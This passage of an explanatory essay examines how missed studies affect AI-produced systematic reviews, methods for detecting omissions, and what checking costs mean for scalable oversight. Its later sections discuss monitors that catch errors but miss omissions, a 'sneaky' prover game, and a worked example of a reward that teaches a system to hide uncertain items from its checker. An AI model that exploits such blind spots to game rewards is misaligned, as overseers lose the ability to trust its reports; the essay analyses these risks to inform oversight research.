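| Add five missed trials at 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| Add one large missed trial at 0 (standard error 0.10) | 0.143 | 0.04 to 0.25 |
| Enter one trial with the wrong sign | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.28 |
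| Enter one trial's standard error as its standard deviation | 0.30 | 0.17 to 0.42 |

The last row uses the mistake from the earlier example, which changed an effect of 0.20 to 1.41. The mistake lowers the trial's weight from 25 to about 20, because a larger standardized difference has a larger standard error, but it still raises the pooled estimate by half. The review would have to miss ten trials with no effect, or three or four with an effect of −0.20, to distort the estimate as much.

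One gross misreading can therefore distort the result more than one missed trial can, but it is also easier to notice. The misreading raises I², the share of the variation between trials that chance doesn't explain, from 0% to 67%. If the review has instead missed five trials, I² for the ten it found stays at 0%.

Every interval in the table excludes zero, so none of these changes would make the result statistically insignificant. That would take 17 missed trials with no effect, but only three at −0.20. The difference follows from a simple formula:

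Error from missing trials = share of the total weight that is missing × (average of found trials − average of missing trials)

The five missed trials with an effect of zero hold a third of the total weight, and their average is 0.20 below that of the found trials, so the error is 0.20 / 3 = 0.067. If the missed trials resemble the found ones, the difference between their averages is close to zero and the review loses only precision. Recall gives a rough estimate of the missed trials' share of the weight, but no information about how their average differs from that of the found trials.

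### When the loss is close to random

Reviews can lose many studies at random and still get nearly the same average. In *Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy*, Norman, Leeflang and colleagues (2019) simulated early stopping in Cochrane reviews of medical tests. A model ranked the records, and screening stopped once the estimate had settled, 15 studies had turned up, or relevant records had become very rare. For each review's main meta-analysis, screening found an average of 70% of the relevant studies, and the estimated accuracy of the test was off by an average of 1.3 percentage points. The researchers expect a larger discrepancy, about 2 points, from simply recalculating published estimates.

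Single results could be much further off, by up to 8 points even among meta-analyses with at least 20 studies. Smaller meta-analyses were more fragile. Adding the last study moved the estimate by up to 16 points in meta-analyses with five or more studies, but by at most 2 points in those with 20 or more. Only 96 of the 1,354 meta-analyses in the data had ten or more studies from PubMed.

Norman and colleagues measured error against the estimate from all the PubMed studies that the original reviewers had included, so their result applies to studies lost in screening. Their ranking happened to distort the estimates no more than a random order did. They note that an incomplete search can be unbiased as long as it finds what is essentially a random sample.

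In *Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation*, Kusa and Knoth (2023) removed publications at random from 32 Cochrane reviews and recalculated 824 outcomes. Removing one publication per review left 95% of outcomes unchanged. Removing five left 76% unchanged, although average recall fell to 63%.

Those figures are less reassuring than they look. An outcome counted as unchanged only if its value stayed the same to within rounding, which probably means that the removed papers had contributed no data to it. About 200 outcomes changed after five removals, and 80 of those disappeared because no remaining study reported them. Only about eight seem to have reversed direction. Half of the original outcomes relied on just one or two studies, so a missed trial can leave a review with no result for an outcome such as a rare side effect, even if its main result barely changes.

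### When the missing studies are different

Machine screening often misses particular kinds of study. *Accuracy of Large Language Models for Literature Screening in Thoracic Surgery* found that models were more likely to reject records when the inclusion criteria were complex. They applied the criteria strictly, whereas human screeners usually let doubtful abstracts through to the next stage. Strict screening is likely to miss trials whose abstracts leave out a required detail. Looser instructions raised the models' recall to 98%.

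Other missing studies also follow a pattern. AutoSynthesis lost a study because it could not download the paper, a problem that would affect paywalled papers as a group. The chatbots that searched for studies in Cochrane reviews tended to miss smaller trials. One small trial has little weight, but if small trials tend to give different results from large ones, missing many of them shifts the estimate.

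Hard-to-find studies have different results in some cases but not others. Norman and colleagues cite research by Sampson and others in which studies indexed in Embase but not in PubMed had consistently smaller effects, though there were probably too few of them to shift most meta-analyses noticeably. They also cite a test by Marshall and others in which searching PubMed alone changed the estimate by 5% or more in 19% of meta-analyses, but the changes favoured the treatment as often as the control. Searching fewer databases therefore seems to add more noise than bias, at least on average.

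Bishop, Sanderson and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Systematic Reviews*, examined the records an AI tool had wrongly rejected at the full-text stage of three completed health reviews. They judged that 12 of the 17 primary publications among these records could have affected the results. Some covered a patient group, place, outcome or time point that no other included study did, and some contradicted the other studies. Removing studies at random makes these kinds of study look unimportant on average. But "could have affected" is a judgement, and the researchers did not report recalculated results. A study from a new country may add useful detail without changing the pooled estimate.

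*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* used a fixed set of rules for its first round of screening. A second procedure gave a different result for 250 of 1,743 records. Resolving those differences recovered three eligible studies, two of which the reviewers describe as among the more consequential in the review.

### How often conclusions change

Earlier tests of shortcuts in human reviews gave conflicting results. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* cites two that checked whether the studies missed by a single screener mattered. Shemilt and others found no change in conclusions, while Pham and others found substantial changes in three of six screenings.

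The results vary partly because a changed conclusion is defined in different ways. Nussbaumer-Streit and others tested shorter searches on 60 Cochrane reviews. According to Norman and colleagues, searching PubMed alone changed the conclusions of 36% of randomly sampled reviews, but only 11% of those with at least ten studies, and the most common change was lower confidence. Citing the same research, Kusa and Knoth report that searching one database along with either a second database or reference lists led to the opposite conclusion in only 2% of cases.

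*Reliability of meta-analyses in ecology and evolution* (Pollo, Lagisz and colleagues, 2025) checked 41 meta-analyses of animals' sexual signals, such as plumage and song, for both wrong numbers and missing evidence. It re-extracted 5,703 effect sizes from 246 of the original papers. On average, the meta-analyses had left out 16% of the relevant effect sizes in papers they used, and had missed at least 10% of the studies they should have included. Many reported effects were about the right size but had the wrong sign.

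After Pollo and colleagues corrected the numbers and added the missing data, the overall result changed between positive and "not different from zero" in 5 of the 41 meta-analyses. Most differences were small, and the researchers consider the meta-analyses fairly reliable, but they had rechecked only about a fifth of the source papers. Fifteen meta-analyses had enough rechecked papers to be recalculated from those alone, and the result changed in three of them. The comparison combines wrong numbers and missing data, so it doesn't show which changed the results more.

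The same difficulty affects the results for otto-SR, the automated system that redid 12 Cochrane reviews. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports that its updated analyses produced newly significant estimates in two reviews and removed significance in one. Missed studies could explain all three changes or none, because some of the added studies may be newer than the original reviews and the new analyses also used newly extracted data.

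A newly significant result doesn't necessarily mean that the estimate moved, either. If ten trials each have a standard error of 0.20 and their pooled effect is 0.10, the result is not significant, because the effect is only 1.6 standard errors from zero. With 18 such trials, the same effect would be 2.1 standard errors from zero and therefore significant. That is about the same proportional increase as from the original 64 studies to otto-SR's 114. If the original reviewers overlooked those trials, their estimate was correct but less certain than it could have been.

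### Putting a price on a missed study

A screening tool that rejects fewer eligible studies usually keeps more irrelevant ones, so choosing a tool means deciding how many irrelevant studies are worth keeping to avoid missing one eligible study. In *LLM4SCREENLIT*, Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025) illustrate this with a penalty of 10 points for each relevant record missed and 1 point for each irrelevant record kept. They apply these penalties to published results for models that had screened about 4,500 records, 172 of them relevant.

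| Model | Relevant records missed | Needless inclusions | Accuracy | Cost at 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 172 | 0 | 96.2% | 1,720 |
| Llama3-Athene 70B | 125 | 82 | 95.4% | 1,332 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90 | 281 | 91.8% | 1,181 |

Gemma had the highest accuracy because it rejected every record and nearly all of them were irrelevant. Llama 3.1 had the lowest accuracy of the three but also the lowest total penalty for errors. It does better than Llama3-Athene if one missed record is counted as worse than about 5.7 needless inclusions, because it misses 35 fewer records but needlessly includes 199 more.

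When eligible studies are rare, this simple sum can make rejecting every record look better than keeping them all. At 10:1, keeping every record would incur a penalty of 4,329 points, far more than rejecting every record. In the running example, the penalty would be 500 points for rejecting all 10,000 records and 9,950 for keeping them, so keeping everything would be better only above 199:1. Few reviewers would accept an empty review as the better option. Madeyski and colleagues instead recommend a weighted correlation between the model's decisions and the correct ones, where zero means no better than chance. It counts each relevant record ten times but gives no credit for rejecting everything. Llama 3.1 scores 0.48 on this measure and Llama3-Athene 0.40. Without the weights, both score 0.29.

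The measure used to choose a model can greatly affect how many relevant papers are missed. In one set of 9,695 software engineering papers, the most accurate model missed 63.3% of the relevant ones, and the model with the best weighted correlation missed 5.8%.

Researchers have used very different ratios to weigh missed studies against needless inclusions. Among 29 papers on screening with language models, Madeyski and colleagues found one that counted a missed study as 30 times worse than a needless inclusion, and another whose score gave recall twice the importance of precision. None of the five papers that claimed to save work included a penalty for missed studies. Madeyski and colleagues support a ratio of 10:1 by pointing out that the preferred model in their reanalyses changed at ratios below 7:1. Their choice of model therefore doesn't depend on the ratio being exactly 10:1, but this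 doesn't show that a missed study is ten times as bad as a needless inclusion.

They want stakeholders to set the ratio for each review and record their reasons in its protocol. For a treatment guideline, the stakeholders would presumably include the clinicians and patients affected by a wrong recommendation and the team that pays for the screening. Missed studies matter less in a broad survey of a field than in a review of whether a drug works. Researchers who compare tools without a particular review in mind should test several ratios and report whether the ranking changes.

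The ratio also depends on what happens after screening. A needless inclusion only wastes some reading time if a person later removes it, but in a fully automated review it may end up in the pooled result. AutoSynthesis included a study of which messages people preferred, although the question was which messages persuaded them. Unless someone also checks the included studies, stakeholders who set a high ratio for such a system would be accepting more wrongly included studies in exchange for fewer missed ones.

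## Ways to make missing studies cheaper to find

Several recent methods help a checker find missing studies by replacing the open question "Is anything missing?" with narrower ones such as "Is the 2014 trial from Lyon missing?" They produce a list of named candidates, which a person or a model checks one at a time. A high penalty for missed studies does not help a checker find them.

Language models can do badly on the open question of what is missing, even when they have all the evidence. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asked which lines were gone. The best model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2% on a measure that combines precision and recall. Three of the models also had to find *Harry Potter* lines that the researchers had inserted into documents, and they averaged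 56.9 points higher on that task.

Those models date from early 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the experiment suggests a cause. A language model attends to parts of its input, and a deleted line leaves nothing to attend to. When Fu and colleagues put a marker in each gap, scores rose by 35.7% on average. But nobody can add such markers to a finished review without already knowing what it lacks. Naming a candidate study may help for a similar reason, because it gives the model something specific to search for.

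### List what should be there, then check each item

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on AI tools that draft a doctor's notes from a recorded consultation. Developers usually test such notes with an LLM judge, another model that compares each note with its transcript and reports any problems. The researchers built 495 pairs of notes, each with a clean version and one containing a single planted fault. The fault was a fact missing from the note in 293 pairs and something added or altered in the other 202.

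The eight judge designs tested varied in what the judge had to check, how it answered and how many times it ran. A judge that guessed would rate a flawed note below the same note without the flaw half the time, for a score of 0.50. The eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Two of the designs showed the same gap with a model from a different company.

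In real use, a judge has no clean version of the note to compare against. When judging single notes, the best of the eight designs flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference small enough to be chance. Asking the judge to look for omissions as well as errors mostly made it flag more notes, both with and without omissions.

Detection improved when the researchers broke the task into steps:

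1. A model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the medically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. Another model removes unsupported and duplicate facts, and grades each remaining one by how much its loss would matter.
3. A judge looks for each fact in the note and records whether it is fully present, partly present or absent.
4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent, and names that fact.

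This pipeline flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the clean ones. A single prompt that told one model to list the facts and check them in the same reply flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the clean ones when the model had enough room to reason. The single prompt cost about 5 cents per note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline, but it returned only a score, so someone would have to reread the note to find out what was missing.

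The list of facts accounts for only part of the improvement. On a subset of the notes, an ordinary judge scored 0.57 on omissions. Giving it the pipeline's list raised the score to 0.63, and also giving it room to reason raised it to 0.70. A simpler pipeline, which skipped the grading but recorded a separate verdict for each fact, reached 0.79. So a checker with a list of candidate trials should probably record a decision on each one instead of reading the list and giving an overall opinion.

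Averaging the verdicts makes a single omission hard to detect. Clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. The difference is small because one missing fact barely changes a total of about 38. Flagging notes with a low average caught 7.6% of the flawed notes, while flagging notes missing even one critical fact caught 20.6% with the same rate of false alarms. A coverage score for a review has the same weakness, since a review that contains 50 of 51 expected trials scores 98% even if the missing trial is the largest.

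### Where listing fails

The researchers also ran three of their methods on 261 notes from commercial products. An independent panel of models had verified an omission in 87 of these notes and found no fault in the other 174.

| Method | Constructed notes with an omission flagged | Clean constructed notes flagged | Real notes with an omission flagged | Real notes with no known fault flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
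| Best of the eight judge designs | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline that lists and checks facts | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt that lists and checks facts | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Both listing methods flagged far more of the apparently sound notes than they had in the constructed test. Some of those flags may be correct, since real notes leave out many facts and the panel may have missed some omissions. After the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold, it caught 32.2% of the notes with omissions and flagged 5.2% of the others. Anyone using such a method on reviews would need to set the threshold on real reviews that had already been carefully checked.

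Listing also fails when a fact is missing from its main place but mentioned elsewhere in the document. In 57 pairs, the researchers removed a fact's main statement and left a second mention elsewhere in the note. The pipeline flagged none of these, and the single prompt flagged four. A review can likewise discuss a trial in the text but leave it out of the meta-analysis, so the checker should look for each candidate in the table of pooled results rather than anywhere in the review.

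The pipeline is poor at detecting added or altered content. It scored only 0.66 on these errors because an invented fact does not remove any listed fact. A checker would still have to compare the reported numbers with their sources.

Omissions from a clinical note are much easier to find than trials missing from a review, because the transcript contains everything the note could have left out. A checker looking for data missed inside an included paper can use the paper in the same way, listing its outcomes before looking at the review's table. No such document exists for missing trials. The nearest substitutes are registry entries, the reference lists of older reviews and the trials named in treatment guidelines, all of which have gaps.

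People may be less prone than models to overlook omissions in particular. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and others in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. That counts against the idea that people generally miss omissions more often than factual errors, but the test was small. It involved 20 primary care physicians and 18 draft replies, four of which contained errors, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

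### Rank the candidates before checking them

A full list of what could be missing may be too long to check. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) shortened the list for summaries of hospital stays. They trained a model on 5,000 past admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's records a clinician would include in a summary. For a new AI-written summary, the software ranks the sentences in the record, and a language model checks whether the summary covers each of the top 100. The software then presents the uncovered sentences as possible omissions.

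Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 admissions. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten as meaningful omissions, compared with 3.3 when a language model did the ranking, so better ranking reduced false nominations. The average would presumably be lower if both clinicians had to agree.

Ranking saves work by leaving most candidates unchecked. The test admissions averaged about 595 sentences, and clinicians' summaries reflected roughly 220 of them. A limit of 100 leaves out more than half of those 220, though many repeat the same information. The model also learns from what clinicians included in the past, so it would give a low rank to anything they habitually left out. A ranking trained on old reviews could do the same to small trials if those reviews tended to omit them.

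### Separate proposing an error from confirming it

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye et al., 2026) describes OSVerify, a system that checks AI-written solutions to mathematical problems. One part, the proposer, receives the problem and the solution, splits the solution into halves and then quarters, and looks for possible errors in the whole text and in each piece. Another part, the validator, receives the solution with one proposed error at a time and classifies the error as imaginary, real but minor, or serious enough to make the solution invalid. The validator runs 16 times on each proposed error, and the system rejects the solution if enough of those runs classify any one error as serious.

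The proposer can make many bad suggestions because the validator filters them. On a set of research-level problems, the open model gpt-oss-120b separated valid from invalid solutions with an AUROC of 0.68 when it judged whole solutions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When it judged specific proposed errors, its AUROC was 0.90. The two figures are for different items, so the gain doesn't directly measure how much better the complete system works.

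Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with a vote among 16 judgments of the whole solution, setting each method to reject at most 5% of valid solutions. With gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify sent human reviewers 46% fewer invalid solutions than the vote did, averaged over three sets of problems. The published rates for GPT-5 mini imply a reduction of about 35%. The researchers chose the rejection thresholds using the test problems, so results might be worse on new ones. They deliberately used fairly weak models to imitate problems too hard for the checker to solve.

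All of these tests were in mathematics, where the proposer can search the text of the solution. A missing trial leaves no text in the review, so a proposer for reviews would have to search outside the document. It could still divide the task in a similar way, perhaps by looking separately for missing trials for each decade, country or drug name. The validator would be easier to adapt because it can check whether a nominated trial exists, is already in the review, and meets the criteria.

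The validator cannot catch an error that the proposer never suggests. With gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify rejected 84.7% of invalid solutions to the Hard2Verify problems. The researchers say the validator had already reached the limit of what the proposer found, so improving the validator further would have done little to catch the remaining 15%.

### Rival searchers and logged exclusions

A rival searcher is a person or model who looks for studies that the review missed. It receives the review's question, criteria and list of included trials, and returns named candidates with enough detail to locate each one. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026), which describes a system for writing test questions, uses a small version of this idea. After drafting an answer key, the model must name three to five more answers that an expert might give, and add any that fit the question. The minimum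 stops the model from just replying that the key looks complete.

That reviewer is the same model continuing the same conversation, so it may miss the same answers again. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* tested a related fix, having models sample candidates and then judge each one. The lists scored between 0.13 and 0.21 on a combined measure of precision and recall, no better than lists the models wrote in one attempt.

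Once a rival has named a trial, an exclusion log lets the checker quickly find out what happened to it. For each rejected record, the screening software logs the failed criterion and the words in the abstract that show the failure. If the abstract lacks the necessary information, the software should note that in the log and send the record on for a full reading.

In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026) compared human and model decisions on just over 1,000 papers from six software engineering reviews, with each model giving a short reason for its choice. One model rejected a study at Volvo Trucks because it did not count the company as part of the software industry. A reviewer who reads that reason can correct the mistake in seconds, then look for other exclusions based on the same narrow definition.

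Other mistakes would be harder to spot from a log. In 49 cases, people kept a paper that the models excluded. The researchers attributed 12 of these to the model reading a term narrowly, 10 to missing information in the abstract, and 14 to the model wrongly inferring the paper's topic. In those 14 cases, the logged reason could look as definite as a correct one. Human mistakes accounted for five of all 108 disagreements, which include cases where the models kept a paper that people excluded.

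When several models select papers, the rule for combining their choices greatly affects how many irrelevant papers people have to read. One of the six reviews needed to pick out studies conducted in industry from 445 papers. Accepting a paper if either of two models chose it would have produced 228 candidates, although the human reviewer considered only 33 relevant. Requiring three models to agree reduced the list to 43 papers, including 30 of the relevant ones, but missed the other three.

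### The human work left in the running example

Suppose the review in the running example missed ten eligible trials. Screening wrongly excluded three, and the search never returned the other seven. The checker then uses a different AI model with web search, a registry search, and a program that follows citations from the 50 included trials. Together they return 600 candidates after software removes duplicates. These numbers are assumptions, as are the reading times of one minute for a log entry or abstract and 15 minutes for a full paper.

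| Candidates | Number | What happens to them | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already in the review | 40 | Software matches and removes them | None |
| Excluded during screening | 360 | A person reads the abstract and logged reason | 6 hours |
| Never retrieved by the search | 200 | A person reads the abstract | 3.3 hours |
| Still doubtful after that | 60 of the 560 above | A person reads the full paper | 15 hours |

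The total is about 24 hours. The work before reading any full papers takes a little over 9 hours, compared with roughly 97 hours for the second conventional search described earlier. If the rivals named two of the wrongly excluded trials and five of the unretrieved ones, the review would grow from 50 trials to 57, and its recall would rise from 83% to 95%.

Along with those seven trials, the rivals nominated 553 wrong candidates. If they had named ten times as many wrong candidates, just reading the abstracts and log entries would have taken over 90 hours and erased most of the saving. Limiting each rival to its best 50 candidates would reduce the work, but a missing trial ranked 51st would not be found.

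The checker also can't tell that the recall is now 95%. The rivals chose the 560 candidates, so these are not a random sample and can't be used to set an upper limit on how many trials remain unfound. To show 95% recall in screening, the checker would still need the random audit. With 52 eligible trials now found among the retrieved records, the audit would have to rule out three further misses. That again means checking about 6,280 excluded records, which takes 105 hours at a minute each.

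The exclusion log could shorten that audit. Suppose software can confirm 8,000 of the exclusions from the database, for example because a record is labeled as an animal study or an editorial. If none of those records is eligible, the checker has to sample only the other 1,950. To rule out three misses among them, the checker has to review about 1,230 records, which takes 21 hours. The database labels could be wrong, so the checker should also test some of the 8,000. The log doesn't help find trials that the search never returned.

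### Candidates that nobody names

A reviewer can judge only the candidates someone names, however many nominators there are. The number of trials the nominators still miss depends on how differently they search. In the study of papers on gaze, a second run of the same model recovered only 27% of the first run's misses, and chatbots from different companies found enough of the same papers to make capture-recapture estimates of the total far too low.

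A checker choosing a fourth rival should therefore look for one that uses different evidence, not another chatbot. A researcher who has run trials in the field might name only five trials, but could know of a small one that was never published in a journal.

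## What the cost difference means for scalable oversight

Most plans for scalable oversight assume that checking work is easier than doing it. That is a good assumption when checking the numbers in a machine-made review's tables, but not when checking whether the review has missed any studies.

### Who relies on checking being easier

The alignment researcher Jan Leike sets out the usual argument in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). Evaluating an AI's work is easier than doing it. If the evaluation is still too hard for a person, a second AI can help. The second AI's job is also easier than the first's, so a person can evaluate its help more easily, and so on. Leike wants to train an automated alignment researcher this way, with people judging its research instead of showing it how to do it.

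In critique methods, a model points out flaws and a person decides whether they are real. Leike's team at OpenAI trained such a critic on programming answers in which people had planted bugs. The critic missed fewer of these bugs than ChatGPT did. People who judged programs with its help were slightly more accurate on average, but the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

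In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers before a human judge, in the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one. Leike describes a related game with an honest model, a "sneaky" model that argues for wrong solutions, and a small model that learns to tell them apart. Unlike debaters, the two arguing models never answer each other or swap roles. On school mathematics problems, people given 45 seconds per solution judged more accurately as this training went on. When a model was trained only to get the right answer, people became worse at judging its solutions.

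Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, also depends on checking. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* uses Sudoku as an example of a task that is slow to solve but trivial to check. Another of its examples is a website like Instagram, which takes a team years to build, though anyone can quickly see whether it works. A quick visit can show that the features a visitor tries work, but not that the site has no security holes.

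An early experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), had a similar limit. People who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant answered questions much better than either the assistant or unaided people, but both sets of questions were multiple choice, so participants could see every possible answer.

### Wentworth's objection and Christiano's replies

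In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disputes the general claim. He argues that people take the idea from problems in NP, which by definition have solutions that are easy to check. His counterexample is a program that eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, but no method can decide for every program whether it stops.

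Paul Christiano, who helped develop debate and learning from human feedback, replied in the comments that the intuition comes from everyday work, where reviewing a paper is easier than writing one and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. He added that an overseer can send back anything that is too hard to check. For example, if someone has to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall and the result is too close to six inches to judge, the overseer can ask for a taller pile.

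An overseer can't use that solution for a review that claims to include every eligible trial, because a new version of the review would make the same claim. The overseer could instead ask for a narrower claim, such as that the review includes every eligible trial among the 10,000 retrieved records. That would be easier to check but less useful to a doctor.

Wentworth answered that checking gets hard when the checker has to rule out every possible problem, especially if someone is trying to hide one. He wrote that reviewing papers seems easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. Christiano replied that delegation needs only a "meaningful probability of being caught". He added that it is very hard to tell whether software has a security hole but usually easy to confirm a correct report of one, and that AI systems can supply those reports.

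Missed trials support both sides of this argument, since a missed trial is easy to confirm once somebody names it, but it is hard to confirm that none were missed. After Christiano had left the discussion, another commenter asked him how an overseer who keeps fixing the problems an AI reports could ever trust it when it reports none.

Wentworth returned to the dispute in a 2024 post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He argues that most things in his house have flaws he didn't know to look for when he bought them, and he expects alignment work delegated to AI to fail in the same way. One commenter objected that Christiano claims only that evaluating something takes less work than making something equally complex, even if neither is easy. For a review, it is possible to estimate how the two amounts of work compare.

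### Two gaps in the same review

The table applies timings from earlier sections to the running example. Going by the six-review extraction study, people take about 0.84 minutes per data item when working without AI and 0.57 minutes when checking an AI's extraction. The completeness check consists of a second search (97 hours) and the 63% audit of excluded records (109 hours).

| Work | Time for a person to do it | Time for a person to check it | Checking time / doing time |
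|---|---|---|---|
| Extract 1,000 items from 50 papers already found | 14 hours | 9.5 hours | 0.7 |
| Produce the same items from scratch, including search and screening | 198 hours | 9.5 hours | 0.05 |
| Find the eligible studies | 184 hours | 206 hours | 1.1 |

These totals leave out the time spent reading full papers to judge eligibility. At 15 minutes each, confirming that the 50 included trials are eligible would add 12.5 hours to the checking. The checking would still take about a ninth as long as producing the items from scratch.

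Checking the stated items is much quicker mainly because the checker doesn't have to find the papers. Once someone has the papers, checking an extraction takes only about a third less time than doing one. Checking completeness takes slightly longer than the original search and screening, because the checker is trying to show that little is missing, which the original reviewers didn't have to do.

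All of these figures compare human work with other human work, which is easy to confuse with comparing human checking to machine production. The LUMEN system produces a review for a median of $22.65. If the checker's time costs $50 an hour, checking the 1,000 items costs about $475 and checking completeness costs about $10,300. Even checking the items therefore costs about 20 times as much as producing the review.

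The two comparisons are useful for different decisions. Someone deciding whether to delegate a review needs to know whether checking it takes less work than doing it by hand, while someone who receives many machine-made reviews needs to know how many they can check. In 1,000 hours, a team could check the reported items in about 105 reviews like this one, but fewer than five if it also checked them for completeness. *LLM verification* (2025), an essay on the economics of AI-written work, warns that easy generation can damage communication where checking takes a lot of work, and gives the quality of academic papers as an example of something that is hard to check.

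### How well machines check

If people can't keep up, other models will have to do some of the checking. The models in *Hard2Verify* were more accurate at judging their own mathematical solutions than at producing them, but this is a low standard. If a model approves every step, its accuracy as a judge equals the share of steps that are right. A model can do better just by rejecting more wrong steps than right ones.

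Weaker models approved almost everything. Judging from the published scores for 1,860 steps, GPT-5 caught at least 78% of the wrong ones, while GPT-4.1 caught about 14%. More reasoning helped, but a majority vote among quick judgments by one small model did not. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the pattern matters more than the scores. Models that were better at solving problems were generally also better at finding mistakes, which suggests that a checker needs some of the problem-solving ability it is checking.

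In one of the failures, a proof divided a problem into cases and left one out, and a model called Seed-OSS-36B approved the step. The human annotators were able to notice the omission because the problem specifies which numbers the cases have to cover.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three kinds of generation-verification gap:

- **Factual:** recognising an answer is easier than recalling it.
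- **Computational:** testing a solution is easier than finding it.
- **Aesthetic:** recognising good writing or art is easier than creating it.

In all three, the checker already has something to judge, so none of them covers the question of whether a list is complete.

Experiments by Davidson and colleagues help explain why naming a trial makes it easier to check. They trained eight openly downloadable models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it, and later training on other material damaged their ability to state facts more than their ability to confirm them. A model might therefore recognise a small trial that it would never name. When the researchers changed the facts, the models gave the new answer to an open question but confirmed both the old and new answers when asked to verify them. A checker that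 relies on a model's memory could therefore approve a trial result that the trial's authors have since corrected.

### A reward that favours omissions

If a checker catches wrong items more often than missing ones, training on its verdicts can teach a system to leave things out. The following example is an illustration with made-up numbers. A system earns 0.1 for each correct item it reports and loses 1 for each error that the checker detects. The checker detects 90% of wrong items and a share d of omissions. The system has found a possible item and believes with probability p that it is correct. Its expected reward is:

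- If it reports the item: 0.1p − 0.9(1 − p) = p − 0.9
- If it leaves the item out: −dp

Reporting is better when p − 0.9 > −dp, which means:

p > 0.9 / (1 + d)

If the checker also detects 90% of omissions, the threshold is 0.9 / 1.9, so the system should report anything it is more than 47% sure of. If the checker detects only 10%, the threshold rises to 0.9 / 1.1, or 82%.

Suppose the system gives 50 candidate trials a 90% probability of being eligible and another 20 a 60% probability, and these probabilities are accurate. With a threshold of 47%, it reports all 70, of which 57 are eligible. With a threshold of 82%, it drops the 20 less likely trials, 12 of which are eligible. Precision rises from 81% to 90%, while recall among these candidates falls from 100% to 79%.

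Dropping the 20 trials adds more errors than reporting them would, but the checker would miss most of them. Reporting the trials would add 8 wrong inclusions, of which the checker would catch about 7. Leaving them out adds 12 omissions, of which the checker would catch about 1. Someone who counted only the detected errors would conclude that the system had improved.

A developer who knew that the checker caught 10% of omissions could correct for this by raising the penalty for a detected omission from 1 to 9. But the detection rate is hard to know and probably differs between trials. If the checker catches only 1% of omitted unpublished trials, the penalty would have to be 90. Penalties that large would make training erratic, and a false report of a missing trial would do a lot of damage.

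Real systems don't usually calculate thresholds like this, and their confidence is often inaccurate. But reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns more reward, so it would push in the same direction if the difference in detection rates persisted.

### Training on an incomplete answer key

Training can also go wrong when the answer key has gaps. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* reports an experiment in which researchers trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to give a word that fits a definition. One copy earned a reward for any word on WordNet's list, and the other for any word on a larger model's list, which contained only about half of WordNet's words. The researchers repeated the comparison six times.

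They also ran it on a task with exact answers, such as naming a number between 20 and 80 that is divisible by 3 or 5. The model-written key for that task was much better and contained 93% of the correct answers.

| Task | Before training | Trained on the model-written key | Trained on the reference key | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that fit a definition, scored against WordNet | 56.7% | 72.6% | 91.1% | 18.5 points |
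| Numbers that fit a rule, scored against exact truth | 88.8% | 95.3% | 97.2% | 1.9 points |

The reference key gave better results in all six pairs on both tasks. The 1.9-point difference is the more trustworthy measure of lost accuracy because, on the word task, the researchers scored the models trained on WordNet's incomplete list against that same list, which gave them an advantage. The problem persisted in larger models, and versions with 7 to 72 billion parameters lost 23 to 32 points on the word task.

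Omissions were probably not the main cause of the 18.5-point loss. Before training, about 26% of the answers that the model-written key rewarded were not on WordNet's list. After training, about 12% of the answers that WordNet accepted were missing from the key. The researchers expected models to stop giving correct answers that the key left out, but this didn't happen. A model that needs only one word can choose a common one that the key is likely to include, but a system that has to list every trial can't avoid gaps in the key.

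The experiment still shows why training on old reviews is risky. A system would lose reward for finding a trial that the original reviewers missed, and nothing in the training would show that the penalty was wrong.

The same paper tests a partial remedy on computer programs, where a set of tests is the answer key. Most of the model-written sets were too strict, and together they rejected 58% to 92% of correct programs, depending on the model. The researchers discarded every set that rejected a program known to be correct. The remaining sets rejected at most about 5% of correct programs, but only 5% to 39% of the sets remained. A developer could similarly discard any review-based key that lacks a trial known to be eligible, but the remaining keys could still lack other eligible trials.

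### Can oversight tolerate missed omissions?

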